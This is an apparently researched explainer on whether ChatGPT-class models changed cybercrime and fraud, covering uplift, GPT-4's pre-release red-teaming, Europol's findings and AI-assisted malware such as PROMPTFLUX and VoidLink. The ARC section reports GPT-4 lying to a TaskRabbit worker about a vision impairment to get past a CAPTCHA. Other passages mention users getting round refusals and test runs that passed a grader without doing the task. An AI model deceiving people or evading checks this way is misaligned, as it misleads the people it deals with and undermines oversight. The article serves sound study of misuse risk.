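# Did ChatGPT-class models change cybercrime and fraud? Real-world misuse and how developers test for it before release

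## What was released, and what would count as a change

Large language models are programs that produce text, including computer code, in response to requests in ordinary language. Fraudsters, cybercriminals and state hackers all work with text and code, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, security firms and AI developers have disagreed about how much the technology helps with fraud and hacking. The disagreement is about misuse, meaning the use of a model by someone who intends harm. Damage that a model does without anyone asking for it is a separate problem. The disagreement is also about ChatGPT-class models, which are general-purpose language models, offered to the public, that follow instructions and write fluent text and working code.

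### The releases of 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT began as a free research preview. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model to refuse inappropriate requests, but acknowledged that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that a separate content filter would miss some unsafe material. Infosecurity Magazine's *One Year of ChatGPT* (2023) dates the launch to 30 November 2022 and names Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI among the rivals that soon followed.

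OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). Paying subscribers could use it immediately, with a usage cap, while developers who wanted to build it into their own software joined a waiting list. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, reported that outside experts had tested the model for misuse and that it refused forbidden requests more reliably than its predecessor, though users could still get round the refusals. On the same day, Anthropic opened two models, Claude and the cheaper Claude Instant, to customers who requested access (*Introducing Claude*, 2023).

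All of these models ran on their developers' computers, so a developer could filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Developers lose most of that control with open-weight models, because anyone can download the model's parameters (its "weights"), run them privately and alter them. Meta meant to share its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers and similar users, but within weeks somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. On 18 July 2023, after more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Meta argued that openness was safer, since thousands of outsiders could find and fix problems. It had also red-teamed the model, which means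 having experts act as attackers to find out what harm it can help with, and it published a policy forbidding certain uses. But Meta cannot monitor how people use copies on their own machines. From the summer of 2023, criminals could therefore use a model without supervision, although the supervised models were stronger.

### How an intrusion and a scam work

Analysts divide network intrusions into stages in different ways. *Hacking with AI*, from DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, uses five phases, condensed from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A ransomware attack on a company would go roughly as follows. In the first phase, reconnaissance, the attacker collects employees' names and email addresses and scans the network to learn which software it runs. The second phase is gaining access. The attacker might use phishing, which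 is sending a deceptive message to obtain money, a password or a way in. Phishing tailored to one person is called spear phishing. The attacker might instead find a vulnerability, a flaw in the company's software, and use an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. In the third phase, the attacker looks for an account with wider powers and moves from machine to machine towards the valuable data. In the fourth, impact, the attacker copies the files, encrypts them and demands payment. The fifth, evading defences, continues throughout the attack, because an attacker whom the company detects early usually gets nothing.

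*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, instead uses an older seven-stage attack chain from the arms company Lockheed Martin, which treats the preparation, delivery and installation of malicious software as separate steps. It focuses on bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker. Help with a stage matters only to the extent that the stage was holding the attacker back.

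In a scam, the victim hands over the money, so the scammer doesn't need to break into anything. The scammer gathers contact details, sets up accounts and perhaps a fake website, sends out an approach, picks out the promising replies, wins the victim's trust, asks for payment and finally moves the money beyond the bank's reach. The effort each step takes depends on the scam. An email that impersonates a company director and asks for an urgent transfer may need very little conversation. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) describes "pig butchering" scams, in which most of the work is talking with the victim at length before committing the fraud. Good prose does not always help the scammer. The paper cites a 2012 argument by Cormac Herley that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply and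 the scammers don't waste effort on the rest.

Lack of skill was part of what held attackers back before 2023, but it mattered less and less. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces the history from the 1980s, when a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools. During the 1990s, beginners started to use tools that others had written, often without understanding them. The tools were hard to operate, so a trade in customer support grew up around them. Sellers then found it more profitable to rent out the tools and support together, an arrangement known as cybercrime-as-a-service. Some groups sell access to networks they have already broken into, others rent out large numbers of hijacked computers, and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill can run parts of the operation.

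Expert skill still mattered for the most sophisticated attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a previously unknown vulnerability can take months of specialist research. Less sophisticated crime was often limited by labour. Hughes and colleagues stress the "boring" logistics of administration, customer management and cashing out, which criminals struggle to automate while police and infrastructure companies try to make it harder. Language also limited anyone who wanted to defraud people in a language they wrote badly. A language model clearly affects this last limit. It is less clear how much it affects the others, because criminals could already hire so much help.

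### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the tools already available. For example, criminals can already rent ransomware kits that encrypt a victim's files, sometimes with the supporting infrastructure included, so a model that writes an equivalent program gives them no uplift. DFRLab similarly doubts that writing custom ransomware was ever a serious obstacle for opportunistic criminals.

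Suppose a beginner with a rented attack kit breaks into 5 of every 100 companies he tries. If he uses a language model instead and still breaks into 5, the uplift is zero, however good the model's code looks. If he uses both and breaks into 8, the uplift is 3 in 100. If he uses both and still breaks into 5, but in a day instead of a week, only his speed has improved. Rodriguez and colleagues call the second case capability uplift, where attackers can do things they previously couldn't, and the third throughput uplift, where they do the same things faster or to more people.

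Measuring a change requires a baseline, and much of the research lacks one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in a given scenario with no significant use of AI, and then the marginal risk, which is what full use of AI by every attacker in the scenario would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) similarly grades earlier studies on whether they describe the existing risk, the existing defences and the evidence of added risk. A 2023 study of spear phishing with language models did poorly. It gave examples of successful scams, but little on how well email services and operating systems already stop them, and nothing on whether a model helps an attacker get past those protections. Even if its findings are correct, they don't show how much language models add to the risk.

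In June 2023, DFRLab directly compared ChatGPT with web search. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week on online hacking puzzles, using either ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) or Google Search and other web resources. ChatGPT was much quicker at supplying simple commands, but on harder puzzles it made mistakes that beginners could not catch. When asked to reverse a 30-character string, it once put 25 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, which made the error easy to miss. One participant followed a wrong answer for more than an hour. Four participants are too few for a reliable measurement, but the design is right because it compares ChatGPT with the search tools attackers already had.

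### Capability, safeguards and use

Arguments about misuse often confuse three questions. What can a model do if nothing makes it refuse? What will it do for an ordinary user when its safeguards (refusal training, filters, account checks and monitoring) are in place? And what do criminals actually do with it?

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its refusals removed or reduced. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. The DFRLab puzzles provided some evidence of how well refusals work. ChatGPT tended to refuse broad questions about breaking into systems but helped with narrow technical ones, and the participants sometimes got past a refusal. Narrow requests are hard to screen because a command that searches files for a password looks like one that searches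 for anything else, so a developer who blocked every such request would also block many honest users.

Neither kind of test answers the third question. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at the network company Cisco, point out that a risk assessment needs to estimate how often an event will happen and how much harm it will do, and that a capability score helps with only part of the first estimate. Criminals take up a technique when it saves money, reaches more victims, needs little expertise or gets past defences, and they may ignore one that does none of these things well enough. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give an example from image recognition. Since 2013 researchers have shown repeatedly that tiny, calculated changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and thousands of papers have followed. But people who want to fool a camera wear a mask instead, and as of early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda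 knew of no documented case in which a criminal had used such calculated changes to do harm in the real world.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on actual use comes mainly from four places, and each has a blind spot.

Criminals discuss their work on forums and chat channels, and *Vibercrime* draws on a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million such posts, going back over 15 years. The posts show what people are curious about, what they complain about and what they try to sell. They also contain much boasting and advertising, and a gang with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret. State hackers and organised crime groups mostly don't use these forums and channels.

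Provider threat reports are developers' published accounts of the malicious users they found and banned. They are the closest thing to direct observation, because developers can read the requests. Google's threat analysts catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and Rodriguez and colleagues drew on that catalogue. The attempts include research into published vulnerabilities, requests for help with scripts and efforts to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. But a request for a better email shows only intent, and the developer seldom learns whether anyone paid. The developer also can't see the users it failed to catch, or people running open-weight models on their own computers. Developers also choose what to publish, and they have reputations and products to protect.

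Incident investigators start with the victim's network and can often reconstruct what the attacker did and in what order. But they recover only the finished email or program, which usually carries no sign of whether a person or a model wrote it. They also see only the victims who noticed the attack and called for help.

Losses and complaints are the closest measures of harm, but they depend on victims reporting, and many things besides AI affect them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no notable rise in phishing reports to the FBI between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual increase up to March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, and then a sudden fall. The group attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, a service that had offered free web addresses. The supply of free addresses may have limited phishing more than the difficulty of writing good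 emails did.

### The four answers

Security specialists use "threat landscape" to mean who attacks, by what methods, at what cost, how often and with what harm. Nearly everyone agrees that some costs have fallen, but they disagree about whether anything else on that list has changed, and when.

The boldest claim is that 2023 was a turning point because anyone could now get fluent text and working code, which brought in new attackers and made old defences useless. James McQuiggan of KnowBe4, a firm that sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that the traditional advice on spotting phishing "pretty much goes out of the window now". If he is right, there should be signs of newcomers succeeding at crimes they could not have committed before.

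Others think existing crime became cheaper without changing in kind. In the same article, David Atkinson, who runs the security firm SenseOn, said that tools for getting round multi-factor login were worth more to criminals than anything ChatGPT could produce. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale, and Hughes and colleagues, in 2026, saw an intensification of existing trends "rather than a rupture". This answer is not entirely separate from the first, because if conversation becomes cheap enough, scammers can spend weeks on victims who were never worth the wages, which changes who gets hurt.

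A third answer is that the change comes later, with agents, which are models connected to tools that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. DFRLab expected autonomy to alter its conclusions significantly, but the best agent it could cite at the time, built on GPT-4, succeeded at only 42 per cent of command-line tasks and 29 per cent of web-browsing tasks. Hughes and colleagues describe a possible end point, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex, in which one person buys a packaged system that does the work of a gang. By March 2026, they had found little sign of widespread technical disruption. The main evidence for this answer is ARTEX, a case of AI-run intrusions in autumn 2026.

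The last answer is that we can't tell from the evidence. Lukošiūtė and Swanda come close to this on phishing, saying it is empirically unclear why there was no surge. Writing emails may never have been the bottleneck, or criminals may have been slow to adopt a tool that works. Either would produce similar figures in the first year or two.

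## GPT-4: the misuse tests before its release in March 2023

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and adding safeguards before releasing it, then published much of what it found. ChatGPT came out during those months, and OpenAI published far less about how it had tested ChatGPT for misuse.

### What OpenAI published before ChatGPT

OpenAI had described its general approach in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), posted nine months before ChatGPT. It analysed risks before a release, started with a small group of users and limited how much each could generate. It had also learned that its forecasts of misuse were unreliable. OpenAI had expected people to use GPT-3, an earlier language model, for misleading political content, and Codex, its code-writing model, for malicious software. It stopped hundreds of people trying to abuse GPT-3, but many of them wanted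 other things, such as spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but a pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations.

Before ChatGPT's release, Khlaaf and colleagues published a hazard analysis of code-writing models in July 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company had used outside red-teamers for its most advanced releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 earlier that year.

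The ChatGPT launch post contains no results from misuse tests. OpenAI wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had led to "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but gave no figures and didn't mention hacking or fraud. It asked users to report problems and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It was particularly interested in harmful outputs that might occur when nobody was trying to cause them. According to a press account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. OpenAI may have run misuse tests on ChatGPT privately, but it seems to have published nothing before the launch on how much this model could help a criminal.

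### How the GPT-4 assessment worked

The main record of the GPT-4 tests is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month to attack it. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields including cybersecurity, disinformation, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare.

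OpenAI began its expert red-teaming with a guess about which areas were most dangerous. It had specialists probe them, changed the model or the systems around it, and then sent testers back for another round. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a specialist can follow up an odd answer and recognise when a plausible one is wrong. But two specialists may try different things, so their findings are hard to compare or repeat.

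The card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI used "GPT-4-early", which it had trained to follow instructions but given few safeguards, to show what the model could do. "GPT-4-launch" had additional safety training. OpenAI left out the earlier raw model because the experts had found it hard to use.

For the additional training, people wrote example answers and ranked GPT-4's own. OpenAI also had a copy of GPT-4 use a written rubric to sort answers into types, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. The training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Some of these requests came from the red-teamers. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The automated tests covered areas such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit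 advice, but OpenAI gave no separate figure for hacking or fraud.

### Findings on hacking and phishing

OpenAI hired outside cybersecurity specialists to test whether GPT-4 could help find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. It could explain some vulnerabilities if the program fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but it did poorly at building exploits for the ones it had identified. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or finding a way through a network, and was worse than them at complex work such as discovering new vulnerabilities. GPT-4 also tended to invent facts, a serious handicap when one wrong detail can make an attack fail.

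In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of a standard set of short programming tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved 48 per cent. On LeetCode, a collection of programming puzzles, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. None of these puzzles involves hacking, but a model that fails most of the hard ones is unlikely to write exploits reliably.

GPT-4 was more useful with text. OpenAI thought it might speed up parts of a cyber operation, such as going through system logs or summarising data collected in an attack. Other testers compared GPT-4 with existing tools for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money, information or access. They tried finding targets, spear phishing and similar deceptions. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was not a "ready-made upgrade", because it struggled to list targets and to use recent information to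 make a message more convincing. But when a tester supplied background on the target, it drafted realistic messages. One expert used it within an ordinary phishing workflow to write tailored emails to a company's employees.

The attacker still had to choose the victim and do the research. The model saved the attacker some writing, which helps only if writing was the step that slowed the attacker down. OpenAI published no response rates for the emails, so the finding that they were realistic rests on the testers' judgement.

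In March 2023, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's cyber capabilities were "not vastly superior" to those of earlier language models, but continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of some steps in an attack. This is close to the view that these models make existing crimes cheaper to commit without creating new kinds of crime.

### The Alignment Research Center's trial

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself and keep running without human help. These tests were mostly about models acting on their own, but they overlap with misuse because a criminal could use a model with these abilities. One of the tasks was a phishing attack on a particular person.

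ARC turned GPT-4 into a simple agent by connecting it to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. In the best-known episode, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of websites. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI cautioned that it had picked the card's examples to illustrate particular concerns, so this one can't show how often such a lie would work. Overall, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources.

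ARC tested earlier versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released. The final model could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem-solving, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had seen. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

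ARC's fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), gives more detail on the phishing task, which included researching the target and creating a fake website. The agent drafted an email in a university's name but left a placeholder where the link should go. ARC's staff also had to step in when the model refused. Across all the tasks, the agents could often make a sensible plan and carry out many of the steps, but they failed when they hit difficulties and completed only the easiest tasks. This time ARC also tested the launch version, which completed three more tasks than the early version. The released model was therefore more capable than the one tested before release, although it was still far from replicating on its own.

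The result soon became outdated because later models could complete much longer tasks. METR, formerly ARC's testing team, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours.

### What the tests could not measure

The cyber assessment did not measure uplift. The specialists judged whether GPT-4 was better than current tools, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment comparing people who used the model with a control group who did not. Its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came closer to measuring uplift. Red-teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases the model saved several hours of research. A similar comparison for phishing, measured in hours per campaign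 or replies per hundred emails, would have been much more informative than the word "realistic".

The testers' expertise also makes their findings hard to apply to beginners. An expert may be right that GPT-4 adds nothing to the standard hacking tools, but a beginner who can't operate those tools might get more or less from it. DFRLab's small trial at least addressed this question.

OpenAI acknowledged that its testers tended to have higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its recruiting probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. It had also designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English. People who write good English gain little from a model's ability to do the same, so these testers were badly placed to notice how it might help scammers who write English poorly.

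OpenAI did not say what result would have stopped or delayed the release. It recommended that "above a safety critical threshold, assurance of sufficient safety is required", but did not say where the threshold was or how to measure it. Developers later adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that oblige them to add protections or limit a release. They also began to publish more scores. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a success rate of 0 per cent over 100 trials of tasks like ARC's. That score still needed human checking because a few runs had passed the automated grader without doing the real task.

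The outside experts, including those who tested for cyber risks, tested early versions of GPT-4 and predecessors of the launch model. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. It left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety, though it said it was committed to independent auditing. After release, outsiders could test the finished product but couldn't repeat the tests on the less restricted early version.

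OpenAI stated many of these limits itself. It wrote that the card was "not comprehensive" and that the safeguards were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". The assessment did not cover customers' own fine-tuning or the model's ability to read images. OpenAI also warned that safety training changes a model's behavior but not its underlying abilities, so someone who gets past the refusals can still use them.

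### Europol's warning

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), a report from the European Union's police agency, came out on 27 March, thirteen days after GPT-4. At workshops run by the agency's Innovation Lab, Europol specialists in fields including organised crime, cybercrime and counterterrorism tried using ChatGPT for criminal tasks. They used GPT-3.5, the public version. When they checked the same uses on GPT-4, all of them still worked, and some of the answers were more advanced.

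OpenAI and Europol agreed that the clearest help was with deceptive writing. Europol expected people with only basic English to impersonate companies and individuals convincingly, and to use the same approach for investment fraud or for emails that pretend to come from a chief executive. Both also thought the technical help was modest. Europol described the malicious programs that ChatGPT could write as basic, and acknowledged that all the information it supplied was "freely available on the internet". Europol thought the model added speed, because a would-be criminal could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps instead of searching for the material and piecing it together.

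Europol and OpenAI differed over beginners. Europol thought even a basic tool could let someone without technical knowledge attack a victim's system, while OpenAI had asked whether GPT-4 improved on tools attackers already had. Both could be right if the beginner would never have learned to use the older tools. But Europol didn't compare its results with what a beginner could do by renting an attack kit, so its report can't show that ChatGPT would bring in criminals the existing market in tools and services hadn't.

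OpenAI and Europol also gave different impressions of the safeguards. OpenAI reported an 82 per cent improvement, while Europol found that all the criminal uses it tested still worked. Both results can be true because OpenAI measured an average over a set of forbidden requests, whereas Europol's specialists looked for any wording that worked, as a determined criminal would. Requests for fraudulent emails, like the narrow technical requests in DFRLab's trial, also often look innocent.

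Europol's evidence also has gaps. The public version of its report gives no number of participants, attempts or successes, and Europol reserved a longer version for law enforcement. Riehle, in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, a summary for European lawyers, called ChatGPT a viable tool for creating malware, but left out Europol's qualifications that the programs were basic and the information already public. Europol also wrote that criminals had quickly used ChatGPT to make malware, but its example was a demonstration by researchers at Check Point, a security company.

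## Malicious code: from short scripts to whole programs

Criminals gained little from the basic malicious programs that Europol described in March 2023, since they could already copy such code from websites. Short scripts that search a disk for documents have been free for decades, so a model that writes one saves its user a few minutes.

Large programs take more work to build and maintain than short scripts. A tool for controlling thousands of hijacked computers needs a part that hides on each machine, a part that receives orders and a server that keeps track of them all. A change to one part can break the others, and somebody has to keep repairing the program. Criminals can copy an existing program for free, but antivirus software will probably recognise it, because such software traditionally compares files with malicious samples its makers have already collected. Even an original program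 becomes easier to catch once defenders have a sample. Before language models, writing and maintaining a large, original program usually took a skilled team, so this is where any real uplift from models should be most visible.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI had studied the complexity of code before ChatGPT existed. Its code-writing model Codex was a GPT model trained further on public code, and programmers could use it through OpenAI's own interface or GitHub's Copilot assistant. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how the company assessed the model's dangers. The company used hazard analysis, a method from safety-critical engineering in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, then rate each by severity and probability. Engineers normally know what the system can do, but nobody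 knew this about Codex, so the team measured its abilities first.

Khlaaf and colleagues graded the difficulty of a coding task by looking at the request. Existing measures of complexity were mostly based on the finished code, for example on the number of different paths through it. That number helps predict bugs but is a poor guide to how much skill the task required. A request becomes harder when it states only a purpose and leaves the design to the programmer. "Sort this list of names" needs almost no design, whereas "build a booking system for an airline" has to be broken into hundreds of smaller tasks before anyone can start writing code. A request also becomes harder when the programmer has to keep track of more things at once.

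| What the request requires | How Codex did |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of variables that depend on one another | Encouraging results with two or three; struggled with four or more, especially in unusual requests |
| Obeying a rule throughout, such as never dividing by zero | Fairly good on short, narrow requests; failed on complex, unusual ones |
| Doing several things at once without conflicts (concurrency) | No correct solutions where the parts had to be synchronised |
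| Using randomness | Good at small tasks, such as generating random numbers |
| Designing a program made of several modules | Struggled; worked best within one function or module |
| Stopping secret data from leaking between parts of a program | Could not write even the building blocks |

The failures at concurrency and design matter most for malware. A server that manages many hijacked computers has to handle them at the same time, and its code has to work with the code running on each machine.

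OpenAI had also measured, in 2021, how Codex's success rate fell as problems required more steps. It built the problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lower case or deleting every third character. Each additional step divided the success rate by two or three. If Codex solved 60 per cent of one-step problems, it would solve between 0.7 and 4 per cent of five-step ones. Human programmers generally don't show this decline, since those who can chain two steps can usually chain twenty.

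The results in the table are less precise because they come from an expert's reading of Codex's answers, without scores. Changing one word in a request could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Codex also did much better on common exercises than on anything new, so the malware code it wrote most reliably was the kind that was easiest to copy.

The team then gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). One of its three sample ratings concerned malicious people using Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. The team rated this 1E, which managers could accept after a review. If the probability had risen two steps, to C, the hazard would have been unacceptable and OpenAI would have had to stop operations. The rating therefore depended on Codex remaining weak, and the team wanted its abilities tested continually.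 The samples did not include criminals writing malware, but they did include Codex accidentally adding further defects to code that already had some. The team initially rated this 2B, which was also unacceptable, so in 2022 the accident looked more pressing than the weapons hazard.

OpenAI's security tests from 2021 found similar limits in Codex. The model was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write pieces of them, such as code that encrypts every file in a folder. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary scanning tools, and no better than an ordinary language model at writing phishing messages. OpenAI also watched forums for signs of misuse and saw enthusiasm for models that write code, but no discussion of using them for malware. It concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to malware development.

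OpenAI expected this to change as models improved. It was particularly concerned about malware that keeps altering its own code. It thought that monitoring users and limiting how much they could generate would contain the threat for a while, but perhaps less well with stronger models. Khlaaf and colleagues suggested further controls, including filters on the model's output and classifiers to recognise malicious requests.

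### The first forum posts

Code written with ChatGPT appeared on a criminal forum three weeks after the chatbot's release. *OPWNAI*, published by the security firm Check Point Research on 6 January 2023, describes three cases.

On 29 December 2022, a forum member shared a program that searched a computer for 12 common types of file, copied what it found and uploaded the copies to a server. He said he had used ChatGPT to recreate malware from published research. Check Point confirmed that the program was a basic file stealer. It sent the stolen files unencrypted, so other people might have been able to read them. His second example downloaded a well-known remote-login program and ran it without the user noticing, and another criminal could have altered the code to install something harmful. He already had technical skill and had posted several attack tools before. Check Point thought he wanted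 to show less able criminals what ChatGPT could do.

On 21 December, a member called USDoD posted an encryption tool and said it was the first script he had ever made. Check Point called it a "hodgepodge" of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files. It could have become ransomware if someone had fixed its errors. On New Year's Eve, a third member explained how to build an online market for illegal goods. The code he published looked up current cryptocurrency prices, as many legitimate websites do.

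The evidence that ChatGPT wrote any of this code comes from the posters. USDoD acknowledged ChatGPT's help only after another member remarked that the code looked like OpenAI's. None of the posters had an obvious reason to lie, but people on these forums like attention. Check Point reported no victims and described the tools as "pretty basic". They were small, familiar programs of the kind Codex could often write.

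Check Point also wrote that many cybercriminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills at all. Of the three people it described in detail, only USDoD clearly fits. He got a script from ChatGPT that he couldn't write himself, but he was already an established criminal who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies.

### Malware that rewrites itself

The most alarming technical claims of early 2023 were about polymorphic malware, which changes its own code but still does the same job, so each copy looks new to software that searches for known files. Virus writers had done this long before language models, but they had to write the code that made the changes. OpenAI had warned in 2021 that a model might produce new variations on request.

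Goldman reported in *ChatGPT's Dark Side* (January 2023) that two researchers at the security firm CyberArk had used ChatGPT to create polymorphic malware. Their program could periodically query ChatGPT for new components. According to ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT*, the researchers said it got past most anti-malware products. But the work took these experts weeks, so it was poor evidence that beginners could do the same.

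In March, Jeff Sims of the security firm HYAS published BlackMamba, a program that records what a person types and requests code from ChatGPT each time it runs. Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors what programs do as well as checking their code. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Can Generate Malware Capable of Avoiding EDR Detection*, Sims argued that BlackMamba could evade EDR too, by combining suspicious actions in a pattern the software had not learned to recognise.

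SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* asked whether BlackMamba was a wake-up call or "scareware". In a demonstration dated 16 March, SentinelOne (2023), which sells EDR software, had ChatGPT write an imitation of BlackMamba that recorded typing and deleted backup copies. When staff ran the imitation, the company's product detected it and shut it down. The demonstration was partly an advertisement, and it did not settle the argument, because staff obtained the code from ChatGPT beforehand and so did not test malware that requests new code each time it runs.

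SentinelOne's objection still has force. A program that steals passwords has to collect them and send them somewhere, however often its code changes, and security software can watch for that. Malware that needs a commercial model also has to contact the company that runs the model, which can block the malware's access.

Google found malware of this kind in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" and listed five programs, three of which Google had seen in real operations. The one closest to the predictions of 2023 was PROMPTFLUX, which requested new versions of its code from Google's Gemini model, although its author had switched off the function that would install them. Google found that the program could not yet compromise a computer or network, and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

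APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. It queried an open-weight model, hosted by another company, for commands to gather information about the computer and collect its documents. It then ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the hackers. The file stealer of December 2022 did something similar, and APT28 could have put the commands directly in the program. Google did not show that using a model made PROMPTSTEAL harder to detect. Newer samples had other disguises added to their code, which may mean that using the model did not hide the program well enough.

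A third program, QUIETVAULT, stole software developers' login credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. The advantage of using AI is clearer here, because a model can recognise a password in an untidy note that a simple search would miss. But Google did not report how many extra secrets QUIETVAULT found this way.

Investigators can find instructions to an AI model in these three programs, so there is little doubt that the malware uses one, but a person may still have written the code.

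### OpenAI's Russian-speaking malware developers

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned because their users were developing tools to control other people's computers, steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and avoid detection. OpenAI connected the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such criminals. It thought one operator managed several accounts.

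The operator kept returning to the same code across conversations, which looked more like ongoing development than casual testing. Many requests required a deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for code to automate routine tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests but wrote general-purpose components, which OpenAI thought the operator probably assembled into malware elsewhere.

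It is well established that AI wrote at least the components in this case, because OpenAI had the conversations. OpenAI could not verify what happened outside ChatGPT, so it could not say whether the finished tools worked or whom they harmed. It found no evidence that its models had given the group novel capabilities, or anything the group couldn't have found in public sources.

OpenAI has an interest in reaching that conclusion, which also doesn't account for speed. A skilled developer who could have looked everything up may work several times faster with a model that finds the errors in his code. Rodriguez and colleagues would count this as throughput uplift, but OpenAI published no data that would measure it.

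### VoidLink

The best-documented case of AI writing a large malicious program is VoidLink. Check Point found the first traces of it in December 2025, in a few unfamiliar Linux programs. VoidLink gives its operator lasting control of cloud servers and hides deep in their operating systems. It can recognise which cloud service it is running on, and according to Elastic's *Illuminating VoidLink*, it has more than 30 add-on modules.

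Check Point Research first thought the program VoidLink was the work of a team. Its initial report, *VoidLink*, credited the developers with a high level of technical expertise and strong command of several programming languages. The firm changed its mind after the developer left an online folder open to the public. On 20 January 2026, it published a second report with the same main title, *VoidLink* (2026), which attributed the program almost entirely to AI, "likely under the direction of a single individual".

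The folder contained source code and planning documents, including a file that an AI coding tool called TRAE had generated from the developer's instructions. The documents planned up to 30 weeks of work for three teams, each using a different programming language. Check Point concluded that the model had invented the teams. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December a test record showed a working program of more than 88,000 lines. That is about 12,600 lines a day, far more than one person or even three ordinary teams would write.

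Check Point had two further reasons for crediting the AI. The code followed the style rules in the planning documents so closely that the firm had little doubt it was written to follow them. And when the firm's researchers gave the leaked plans to the same tool, it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

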